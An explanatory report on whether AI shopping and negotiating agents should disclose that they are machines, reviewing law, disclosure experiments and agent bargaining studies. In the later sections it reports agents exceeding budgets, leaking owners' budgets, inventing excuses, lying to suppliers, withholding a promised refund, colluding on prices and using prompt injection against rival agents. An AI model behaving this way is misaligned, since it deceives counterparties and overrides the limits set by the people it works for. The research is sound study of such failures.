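Some civil-law countries require more candour from everyone. Under Article 1112-1 of the French Civil Code, a party who knows something decisive to the other's consent must disclose it if the other legitimately doesn't know it or trusts them to tell. The duty excludes estimates of value, so Ben could keep quiet about what he thinks the piano is worth. Ana could argue that he had to tell her a program with no final say was negotiating. But the information must be directly linked to the contract's content or the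 parties' qualities, and Ben might answer that his choice of writing tool is linked to neither.

An honest agent can still treat people harshly. If it infers from Ana's messages that she is moving house on Friday, it can wait until Thursday and offer €400 without saying anything false. A human buyer could do the same, and most legal systems would usually allow it. Anthropic's word "considerate" may imply restraint, but a developer can't work out from it how much money a user should give up for a stranger.

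### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that people can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. If Ana had known she was dealing with a machine, she would probably have asked Ben to confirm the price. A job applicant might prepare differently for an interview with a machine, and someone writing about a bereavement may not want to confide in one. On this view, hiding a machine's involvement wrongs people even if they lose no money.

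The main objection to requiring the notice is that it could harm people who rely on agents. Someone with a speech impairment may use one to telephone a landlord, and a blind person may need one to use a badly designed website. If landlords and shops respond to the notice by hanging up or offering worse terms, these people have few alternatives. And if most callers who use an agent are disabled, a landlord who hears "I am an AI assistant" can infer that the person it represents is probably disabled, which they may want to keep private, although this matters less as agents become common.

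Deaf people faced this problem long before AI. When they phone through a relay service, an operator speaks their typed words aloud, and some businesses hang up because they mistake the call for a sales pitch or a scam. American regulators kept the operator's introduction, but disability rules require businesses to treat relay calls like other calls. A similar rule would suit AI agents, though it would be harder to enforce, because a landlord who dislikes them can claim the flat is taken.

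Naming the principal also creates a risk of discrimination. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent booking requests to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were about 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with white names. A marketplace could reduce this risk by verifying Ben's identity, telling Ana only that it has done so, and releasing his name once they agree a price or have a dispute. She would then have a name for her claim form. This may not satisfy the Commission's guidelines as written, but it would serve most of their purpose with less harm to people who face discrimination.

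There is a stronger case for telling people that a machine is acting than for giving them the user's name at the outset. Users do not need to disclose why they use an agent.

### May a business refuse to deal with agents?

Businesses can generally choose their customers, as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully. They also have understandable reasons for turning agents away. A restaurant may want to stop resellers, and a small shop may not have time to answer a hundred automated questions about one lamp. A blanket ban is riskier because British and American law requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their practices for disabled customers, so a shop might have to admit the agent of someone who can't use its website any other way.

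Large platforms have a weaker case for refusing agents, because doing so can also protect their own assistants from competition. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make them admit registered agents on fair terms and offer rivals the same access as their own assistants. In return, agents would have to prove who authorised them. According to Warner's office (2026), one of the bill's aims is to make this authorisation clear to third-party websites.

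By guaranteeing access, that exchange gives developers less reason to disguise their agents as human customers. An unlimited right to refuse rewards that disguise, because a business can refuse only the agents it recognises. However, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user, as Perplexity's assistant does. Those agents could continue to access platforms without identifying themselves, and the bill would give smaller shops and private sellers no better way to recognise them.

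### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Several of these arguments depend on facts that researchers can test. They can have an agent make the same offer with and without a notice and see whether sellers refuse it, ask for confirmation or demand more money. To test the worry about disabled users, they would have to vary whether the notice hints at a disability, because an average over all users could hide a large effect on a few. They can also ask sellers whether they believe an agent's stated limit, or instruct agents to be honest or considerate and measure how much worse off this leaves the user.

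Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a study found that a rule requiring AI agents to disclose what they are costs disabled users €10 per purchase and saves sellers the same amount in failed deals. Someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent to the rule. Someone who gives priority to people with fewer alternatives would oppose it or want the disabled users compensated. Someone who thinks sellers have a right to know whether they are talking to an AI would keep it even if it saved them nothing.

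## Experiments on telling people they are dealing with a machine

The main worry about mandatory disclosure is that people will hang up on an AI agent, or offer its user worse terms, as soon as it identifies itself. Experiments have produced very different results, with purchases falling by about four fifths in one and a prominent AI label making no measurable difference in another.

### Two studies from 2019

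In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, had much shorter calls, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

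Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot, and about half were misinformed about which it was. This let the researchers separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of believing the partner was a human or a bot.

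People cooperated with the bots in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% with humans. But when people knew their partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Believing that the partner was a bot made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, it made people less willing to cooperate, whatever the partner had done before. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice had almost no effect.

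Neither study used a language model. The sales calls were highly structured, and the game bot only chose between two moves.

### Later sales and service experiments

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which a voice chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers who used YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. When it identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. The effect was much smaller than in the 2019 sales calls, perhaps because the chatbot was offering drivers work, not asking them for money. The paper appeared in 2026, but its manuscript number dates from 2022, so the calls probably predate ChatGPT.

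A label on text can also affect what people buy. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports an experiment that Choi and colleagues ran on an Asian car-sales site from November 2024 to August 2025, with 152,634 people. Users saw summaries of customer reviews that were unlabelled, attributed to AI or attributed to a human editor, but they did not talk to an agent. According to Holtz, who prepared a discussion of the paper, the AI label increased engagement early in the shopping process but reduced later conversion, compared with identical unlabelled summaries. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so buyers had good reason to be careful.

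*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered experiment in which a language-model customer service agent phones 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half of them, the agent adds a sentence on why an AI is calling, for instance that this means an earlier appointment. The registration lists no results, so the experiment is either still under way or unpublished. It can show whether an explanation helps, but not how the agent would have done without saying that it is an AI.

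### Bargaining when someone else's AI decides

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for a real person, who kept the money it earned. The main experiment had 2,905 participants and used five short economic games. In some groups, players gave two answers for each game, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

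People treated ChatGPT worse than humans in all five games. For example, 62% trusted it with money, compared with 74% who trusted a human, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. The person behind the AI bore part of the cost. Letting that person personalise ChatGPT's decisions didn't help. Asking people for two answers side by side may have exaggerated the difference, because it suggests that the answers should differ.

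Other participants knew that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether their partner had. They behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to use the AI. Suspecting a machine therefore had less effect than knowing about one, and this difference gives users a reason to hide their agents. Participants delegated slightly more often when the other side couldn't find out, in 41% of decisions compared with 38%.

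Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a larger penalty. In their experiment, 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, and the points lost value over time. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all the players were human. Players didn't know their own label.

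In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled "human". When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 2.4 points to the "AI" and 3.3 to the "human". AI-labelled players joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from getting less in the deals they did join, so a rule that only stopped people from refusing to deal with agents would not prevent most of the loss.

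Because real people made every decision under the same rules, the penalty can't be a response to an AI that bargained badly. It could still reflect a guess that an AI would accept less. The comparison is also between an AI label and a human label, whereas a seller like Ana normally sees neither. Dvorak and colleagues' result for uncertain players suggests that she would treat an unlabelled account roughly as human. If so, Ben's agent would face a similar penalty for disclosing that it is an AI.

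### When an AI label changes nothing

Experiments on persuasion have found much smaller effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans were given an AI-written message about a public policy, which was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on this shift, although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

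Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live conversation in the week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults chatted with a language model that argued for one of 60 policies, in what the researchers presented as outreach by a campaign. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, but the notices differed:

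| Notice | Rise in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat and a banner during it, with an AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for | 6.3 points |

Participants learned almost nothing new from the AI label, since 98–99% of them in every group said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

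It isn't clear which part of the longer notice caused this. The notice also quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide its persuasive goal, and reading that would make most people wary. Ana might react far less if Ben's agent wrote "I'm trying to get the lowest price for Ben", because she would expect any buyer to want that.

People also seem fairly relaxed about AI that helps a person write. In two trust games with real money, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found that recipients mostly trusted senders no less after learning that AI had helped with their messages. A human still sent those messages and decided what to do with the money, as Ben would if he only used AI to polish his emails.

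### The timing, wording and visibility of a notice

Luo and colleagues found that telling customers later that they were dealing with a machine did less damage to sales. This helps the seller, but the later customers find out, the less they can do with the information. The EU requires disclosure by the first interaction, so a company there couldn't delay it to protect sales.

Some researchers suggest making the agent more likeable instead. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief, advises companies to disclose before the conversation and then use emojis, humour and personalisation. Interjections and filler words from Xu and colleagues' chatbot raised the drivers' response probability by more than 5.6% and their intention to accept an order by more than 10.1%, and still improved results when the chatbot had identified itself. But people may forget that a voice has announced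 it is a machine if it then says "um", and response rates don't measure whether they did.

*Feeling or thinking?* (He and Huang, 2026) found that users of online education disliked an emotional style of AI customer service more than an analytical one. Telling users early that they were dealing with an AI weakened one cause of this dislike, the impression that the emotional agent was less intelligent. Each of the three experiments had only 120 participants. The earlier studies reviewed in the paper disagree on when to tell people. One favours telling them before the conversation for services that involve a lot of contact and afterwards for those that involve little.

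Most experiments make sure that people see the notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of people shown the plain AI label remembered it, but 29.5% of people shown no label also said they remembered one. Companies should therefore be careful when relying on customers' answers about notices. Godazgar and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't identify their opponents' labels at the end. These methods show how people react to a notice they have taken in. A small grey line above a real chat window would probably have less effect.

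None of these experiments compares "I am an AI" with "I am an AI acting for Ben". Godazgar and colleagues came closest, telling some groups that an AI player was an independent agent and others that it might be deciding for a human. The penalty was £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, too small a difference to show that mentioning a human helps, although the data don't quite rule out a modest benefit. Players never learned who the human was. The game also paid everyone automatically, so players had no practical use for a name, whereas Ana needs Ben's name because he may refuse to pay.

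In a better test for her situation, researchers would send sellers the same offer in four versions: with no notice, with a notice disclosing the AI, with one that also names Ben, and with one that adds that he must confirm the price. They would then count how many sellers turn other buyers away before anyone has confirmed.

### Have people become used to AI?

These experiments differ too much to show whether the effect of telling people has shrunk over time. In 2019, it cut purchases of a financial product from a caller by four fifths. In 2026, it had no effect on how far a chat changed people's opinions, but nearly everybody recognised that they were chatting with a machine. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment on similar people several years apart.

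Several studies contain partial evidence on familiarity. One of them, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, is about computer-generated characters that promote products on social media.

| Study | Kind of familiarity | What happened to the negative reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Customers' earlier experience with AI | It was weaker |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | 50 rounds with the same partner | It persisted |
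| Dvorak and colleagues | Earlier use of ChatGPT | It was not significantly weaker |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Ten rounds with the same partners | It showed no clear change |
| *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* | Earlier contact with virtual influencers | It reversed |

People who choose to use AI may have liked it from the start, so the studies of earlier experience with AI can't prove that familiarity changes minds. The games avoid this problem, but they last only minutes. Getting used to AI could also mean learning when not to trust it. The bargaining study shows that a penalty still existed in 2026, when most Americans had heard of chatbots and many used them.

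### What people say they want

In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 74% of respondents strongly agreed that they would want a financial company to tell them if AI was involved in what it does for them. The nationally representative sample consisted of 4,073 American adults, interviewed in September and October 2025. "Involved" could mean a chatbot or a fraud check that the customer never sees, so the question covers much more than a notice at the start of a conversation.

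People give similar answers about health care. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and asked how important it is for doctors and other providers to tell patients about any use of AI in their care. Most said it was "extremely" or "very" important, according to Pew's summary, *Most Americans say it's highly important that their healthcare provider tells them*. A majority wanted to know even if the AI only did administrative work (Pew Research Center, *Majority of Americans say they should be told*).

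Most people surveyed also want to be able to reach a human. In a survey of 2,122 American adults by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits (The Independent, *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, 2026). The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers, and 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must offer access to a human.

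Twilio, which sells software for contacting customers, surveyed 4,800 consumers in 15 countries for *Your customers don't hate AI* (2025). Of these, 76% think an AI agent should identify itself at the start, and 22% say this happens to them. The second figure depends on people knowing when they have met an agent, and many don't. Customer Experience Dive reports that 72% of the consumers thought they could recognise an AI voice, but 90% failed when they heard AI-generated clips. By contrast, almost all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised a text chatbot that wrote long, polished arguments. A notice is probably more informative on the telephone, or in a short message such as "€850 is fine", than in a chat window on a company's website.

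People sometimes choose a machine over a human. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied 70,000 people applying for real jobs. Most were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, assigned at random. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth, another group could choose their interviewer, and Fortune (2025) reports that 78% of them picked the AI.

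The survey answers may still be sincere. Someone may want the option of a human for a disputed bill and still prefer a machine for a first interview. Survey questions also rarely mention that a human might cost more or take longer to reach. Experience can make opinions more favorable. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 20% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, but among those who had experienced an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. Opinions of service chatbots were worse, with 36% positive and 42% negative among people who had encountered one.

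The finding that a label often leaves people's opinions unchanged is compatible with their wish to be told. They may want to know who is talking to them and then judge the argument on its merits.

### What a lost sale means

Luo and colleagues attribute their result to a subjective bias against machines, because the chatbots were objectively competent. But they measured competence largely by sales, and selling more of a financial product benefits the company without necessarily benefiting the customers. Some customers may also have bought from the undisclosed chatbot because they found it hard to refuse what they took to be a person, in which case the notice made it easier to refuse.

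Suppose an agent phones two groups of 1,000 people to sell insurance, and only one group gets a notice that the caller is a machine. The notice reduces sales from 100 to 20. Researchers then count cancellations over the following year.

| | Buyers who cancel without a notice | Buyers who cancel with a notice | What happened to the 80 lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that suits most buyers | 10 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 72 would have lasted |
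| Policy that suits few buyers | 60 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 22 would have lasted |

Sales initially fell by 80% in both cases, but in the first the notice mainly put people off a policy they would have kept, while in the second it mostly prevented purchases they would have regretted. Cancellations are an imperfect measure, since people forget to cancel, but they are much more informative than sales alone. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) used similar measures in online retail and found that AI tools increased purchases without leading to more returns or worse ratings, though it didn't test disclosure.

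People can also have sensible reasons to avoid a machine. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), 400 people described a recent customer service episode. Their accounts suggest that chatbots are quicker to reach but less likely to resolve the request. A customer who hears "I am an AI" and asks for a person may be drawing on experiences like these. The customer may misjudge an unusually good agent this way, but can't yet know that it is good.

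Evidence of quality can make people less reluctant to deal with a machine. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% once its quality was evident. When they didn't know the source, the figure was 53.7%. Evidence of quality therefore removed most of the reluctance, leaving a gap of about seven points that quality can't explain. Participants in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study had received only a sentence of reassurance, which they had little reason to believe. A company that wants customers to stay on the line could publish how often its agent resolves requests, ideally with an outside check.

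The evidence that distrust was a mistake is better in the prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers could see everyone's earnings and people who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more. In bargaining, a point that Ben's agent loses goes to somebody else, so lower offers to an agent may be unfair to its user without being irrational. The persuasion experiment leaves open whether halving the chatbot's influence protected people from misleading arguments or left them worse informed because they discounted sound ones.

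Customers may be entitled to refuse to deal with an agent even when refusing leaves them worse off. Nobody has to justify disliking automated sales calls, and buyers reject companies for more trivial reasons. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that concealment could be justified only if the people dealing with the machines consent to it. An agent can't ask for this consent during a call without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. The surveys are the closest evidence of whether they would agree, and they show strong support for disclosure. However, respondents weren't asked whether they would still want disclosure if it meant missing some good offers.

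## Experiments with agents that negotiate and buy

Even if Ana is told that she is dealing with Ben's AI agent, she won't know from that how well it bargains. If she uses an agent too, the difference between the two models can change the price by a tenth or more. Researchers have learned this mainly by having agents bargain with each other, and they know much less about what happens when a person bargains with an agent.

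### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent then had $100 to spend. It posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping pong balls.

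Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run was real. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let the researchers compare the prices the same item sold for when different models represented the buyer or seller.

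On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Some of the average difference may come from Opus finding more eager buyers rather than haggling better, but the owner benefits either way.

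The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they learned which one was real, and rated the deals for fairness on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

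This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so complaints in opposite directions could average 4. And 28 people are too few to show that most users wouldn't notice. But the participants could compare four versions of the same week, whereas Ana would see only one price.

### What a weaker model costs a seller

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found a gap between models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

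With DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, on both sides, the final price averaged 6.11% below retail. The researchers then replaced one side with a weaker model. Applying their average discounts to Ana's €900 asking price gives these results:

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Discount in the study | Price of the piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | €845 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 2.99% | €873 |
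| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 17.35% | €744 |

The weak model costs Ben €28 but Ana €101. Two other weak models would cost her €46 and €63. If she were a dealer who had paid €600 for the piano, the €101 would be about 40% of her profit.

Sellers have more to lose in this design because two strong agents settle only 6% below the retail price. A weak buyer can lose only that 6% before paying full price, but a weak seller can drop the price down to cost. In Anthropic's market, where second-hand goods had no official price, using a weak model cost buyers and sellers about the same amount.

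Zhu and colleagues also report that weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. These percentages are based on average payments of more than $1.2 million, so they mostly reflect home sales. The discounts are a better guide to the sale of a second-hand piano, though an imperfect one, because a second-hand asking price is not quite the same as a retail price.

All nine models are now old, but better models won't necessarily close the gap, because it depends on the difference between the two sides' models. In a further test of six sizes of one model family, the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Someone who relies on a small free model could therefore remain at a disadvantage against a company that pays for a large one.

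A newer experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

An owner who ends up with a dull book in the swap also can't easily tell whether the agent misjudged their taste or was outbargained. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, while random guessing would have agreed on 50%.

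### The advantage of answering first

A seller can also lose before any bargaining starts. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistants shopped for customers and other agents sold for fictional businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Agents could search, exchange messages, send offers and pay.

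The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search function found the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

A restaurant with better food but a slower agent would lose orders this way and never learn why. Ana, who answers on her phone after work, would probably do even worse, although the simulation included no human sellers. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding offers for a few minutes and delivering them together.

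### Budgets that agents exceed or give away

Ben's agent paid €850 with a limit of €600. Zhu and colleagues counted how often buyers' agents did something similar:

| Model | Negotiations in which the buyer's agent exceeded its budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
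| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

The two weakest bargainers were among the models that went over budget most often, but o3, the strongest, did so more often than four other models. Skill at bargaining therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its budget.

Agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. The researchers had made some budgets impossible to see whether agents would walk away. Ben's limit, a third below the asking price, is a tight budget of this kind. At a 2% violation rate, 100,000 such negotiations would leave 2,000 buyers in his position.

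Sellers' agents made the corresponding mistake, accepting less than the goods had cost, in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. With either mistake, the agent's own user bears the immediate loss if the law holds them to the deal. The other side benefits, but may have to defend the deal if the user disputes it.

Buyers' agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller. Some paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure.

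An agent in Anthropic's market was just as candid when it offered $3 for the ping pong balls and added that its owner had let it buy something for less than $5. A shop could exploit this by having its agent ask every customer's agent for a budget, and customers who never read the conversation wouldn't know why they had paid so much.

### How often do agents lie?

False statements are harder to count than overspending, which can be checked by comparing the price with the limit. One Anthropic employee told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it had up to $100 for a bike, then pleaded that it didn't have much and got the price down from $75 to $65. The plea was false, but so theatrical that a human seller would hardly have believed it.

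Another agent in the same market said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a human online. The company doesn't report how often agents made up such things, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor the large competition described below counted lies.

In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave agents goals that conflicted with telling the truth, such as selling a car with known flaws, and had them talk to simulated people. Every model was truthful less than half the time. The scenarios were designed to reward lying, so agents are probably truthful more often in ordinary sales.

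In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices and promised them exclusivity while buying elsewhere. It also promised a customer a refund that it never sent. A seller therefore can't rely on Anthropic's rule against lying when the user's instructions strongly encourage the model to break it. But the simulation can't show how often this happens in real deals.

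An agent can also cheat without saying anything false. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection to make the other agent reveal what terms it would accept. It answered any worse offer by asking, "how am I supposed to do that?"

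The entrant who wrote those instructions worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and newer models may resist the trick better. Vaccaro has continued the research, which now covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). The article also mentions an agent that used prompt injection to try to get private information from the other side.

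### Does telling an agent to be nice cost its user money?

In the competition, a model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached agreement more often, but they got less from their deals than other agents did, while dominant agents got more.

Warmth still helped overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another. For example, a landlord might accept a lower rent in return for a longer lease, which could leave both sides better off. When the two sides negotiate only a price, whether warmth helps depends more on the user's alternatives. If Ben wants Ana's piano in particular, a friendly agent that closes the deal may serve him best. If twenty similar pianos are for sale, he can risk using a tougher agent that loses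 a few of them.

These are correlations, because entrants wrote their own instructions and the warm agents may have differed in other ways. A warm agent may also be unfair or dishonest. The agent with the best combined score, which prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, ranked in the 93rd percentile for how much value it claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. The other agent reported its satisfaction in a questionnaire, so it could have been satisfied with a poor price.

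Project Deal found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. In the book swap, which could be rerun many more times, agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网. Some cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one. This left those owners worse off, though only a little since the books were free, and many might have agreed to it if anyone had asked them.

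Instructions to be honest bear more directly on what Ana is owed. In *AI-LieDar*, telling models to be truthful made them more honest, but they still lied in some conversations. A company that wants honest agents would therefore have to test them as well as instruct them. The same tests could compare prices and completed deals with and without the instruction.

Anthropic appears undecided about how hard an agent should bargain. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company has been asking law firms how negotiators can be loyal to a client while respecting the other side. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. One idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This document could also help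 Ana if she were allowed to see it. The Financial Times report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

### People bargaining with agents

When people bargain with an agent for fun, they often win. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic reports that the model also passed up $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded another AI shopkeeper to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

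In these stories the counterparties gained and the shop lost, the opposite of what Ana has to fear. But the customers knew they were dealing with a machine, enjoyed testing it and had nothing at stake, so the stories can't show how an ordinary seller would fare against an agent that has compared her price with hundreds of others.

By the time of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues had begun to study this more systematically, and 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the competition's agents. The researchers wanted at least 100 negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking, so they had enough to rank about 15 agents. They found that people's impressions of a negotiation correlated moderately with those of their AI counterparts. They did not report whether people got better or worse terms than they would have from another human.

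The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues suggests that people who know they face an AI may protect themselves by offering it less. It doesn't show what happens when they don't know, or when the agent bargains better than they do. The evidence on how much people lose when they face a skilled agent is therefore much weaker than the evidence on unequal agents.

### Losses that nobody complains about

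Rights to an explanation, a human review or a refund help only people who suspect a problem. Suppose Ana's agent sells the piano for €744 after a friendly exchange, when a better agent would have got €845. She can read every message and find nothing wrong, because even a complete record of the sale wouldn't show that a higher price was possible.

Even if she discovered the €101 difference, she might have no claim against Ben. The law generally lets a good negotiator get a better price than a poor one, and using a stronger model is not fraud. She might have a complaint against the company that supplied her agent, if it had promised her a better one.

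Hidden wrongdoing is different because the seller would have a claim if she knew about it. Suppose an agent invents rival offers and 1,000 sellers each accept €100 less as a result. If ten of them find out and get their money back, the agent's users repay €1,000 and keep €99,000. When so few sellers find out, a right that depends on complaints hardly discourages lying, however easy it is to complain.

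Even someone who compares several offers may be unable to detect some losses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among Claude agents in its experiments. If several sellers' agents colluded to keep prices high, a buyer would see similar quotes everywhere and assume they reflected the market price.

Someone who can see many deals therefore has to look for these losses. Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that good governance will require systems for measuring what agents achieve in bargaining.

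A marketplace could compare the prices that people with and without agents get for similar goods. A developer could rerun past negotiations with a different model on one side, as Anthropic did, and check a sample of messages for invented facts. Both would have to protect the privacy of the people whose conversations they used. A regulator may also have to make them publish the results, since a company that sells both a cheap agent and an expensive one has little reason to tell customers how much money they lose by using the cheap one.

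## Audits of what deployed agents disclose and whether people can challenge them

Developers publish little about how their agents treat people other than their users. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 leading agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 21 had no documented default for telling people they are dealing with AI. Other researchers have questioned the models directly or counted how often people use the rights they already have.

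### What developers document

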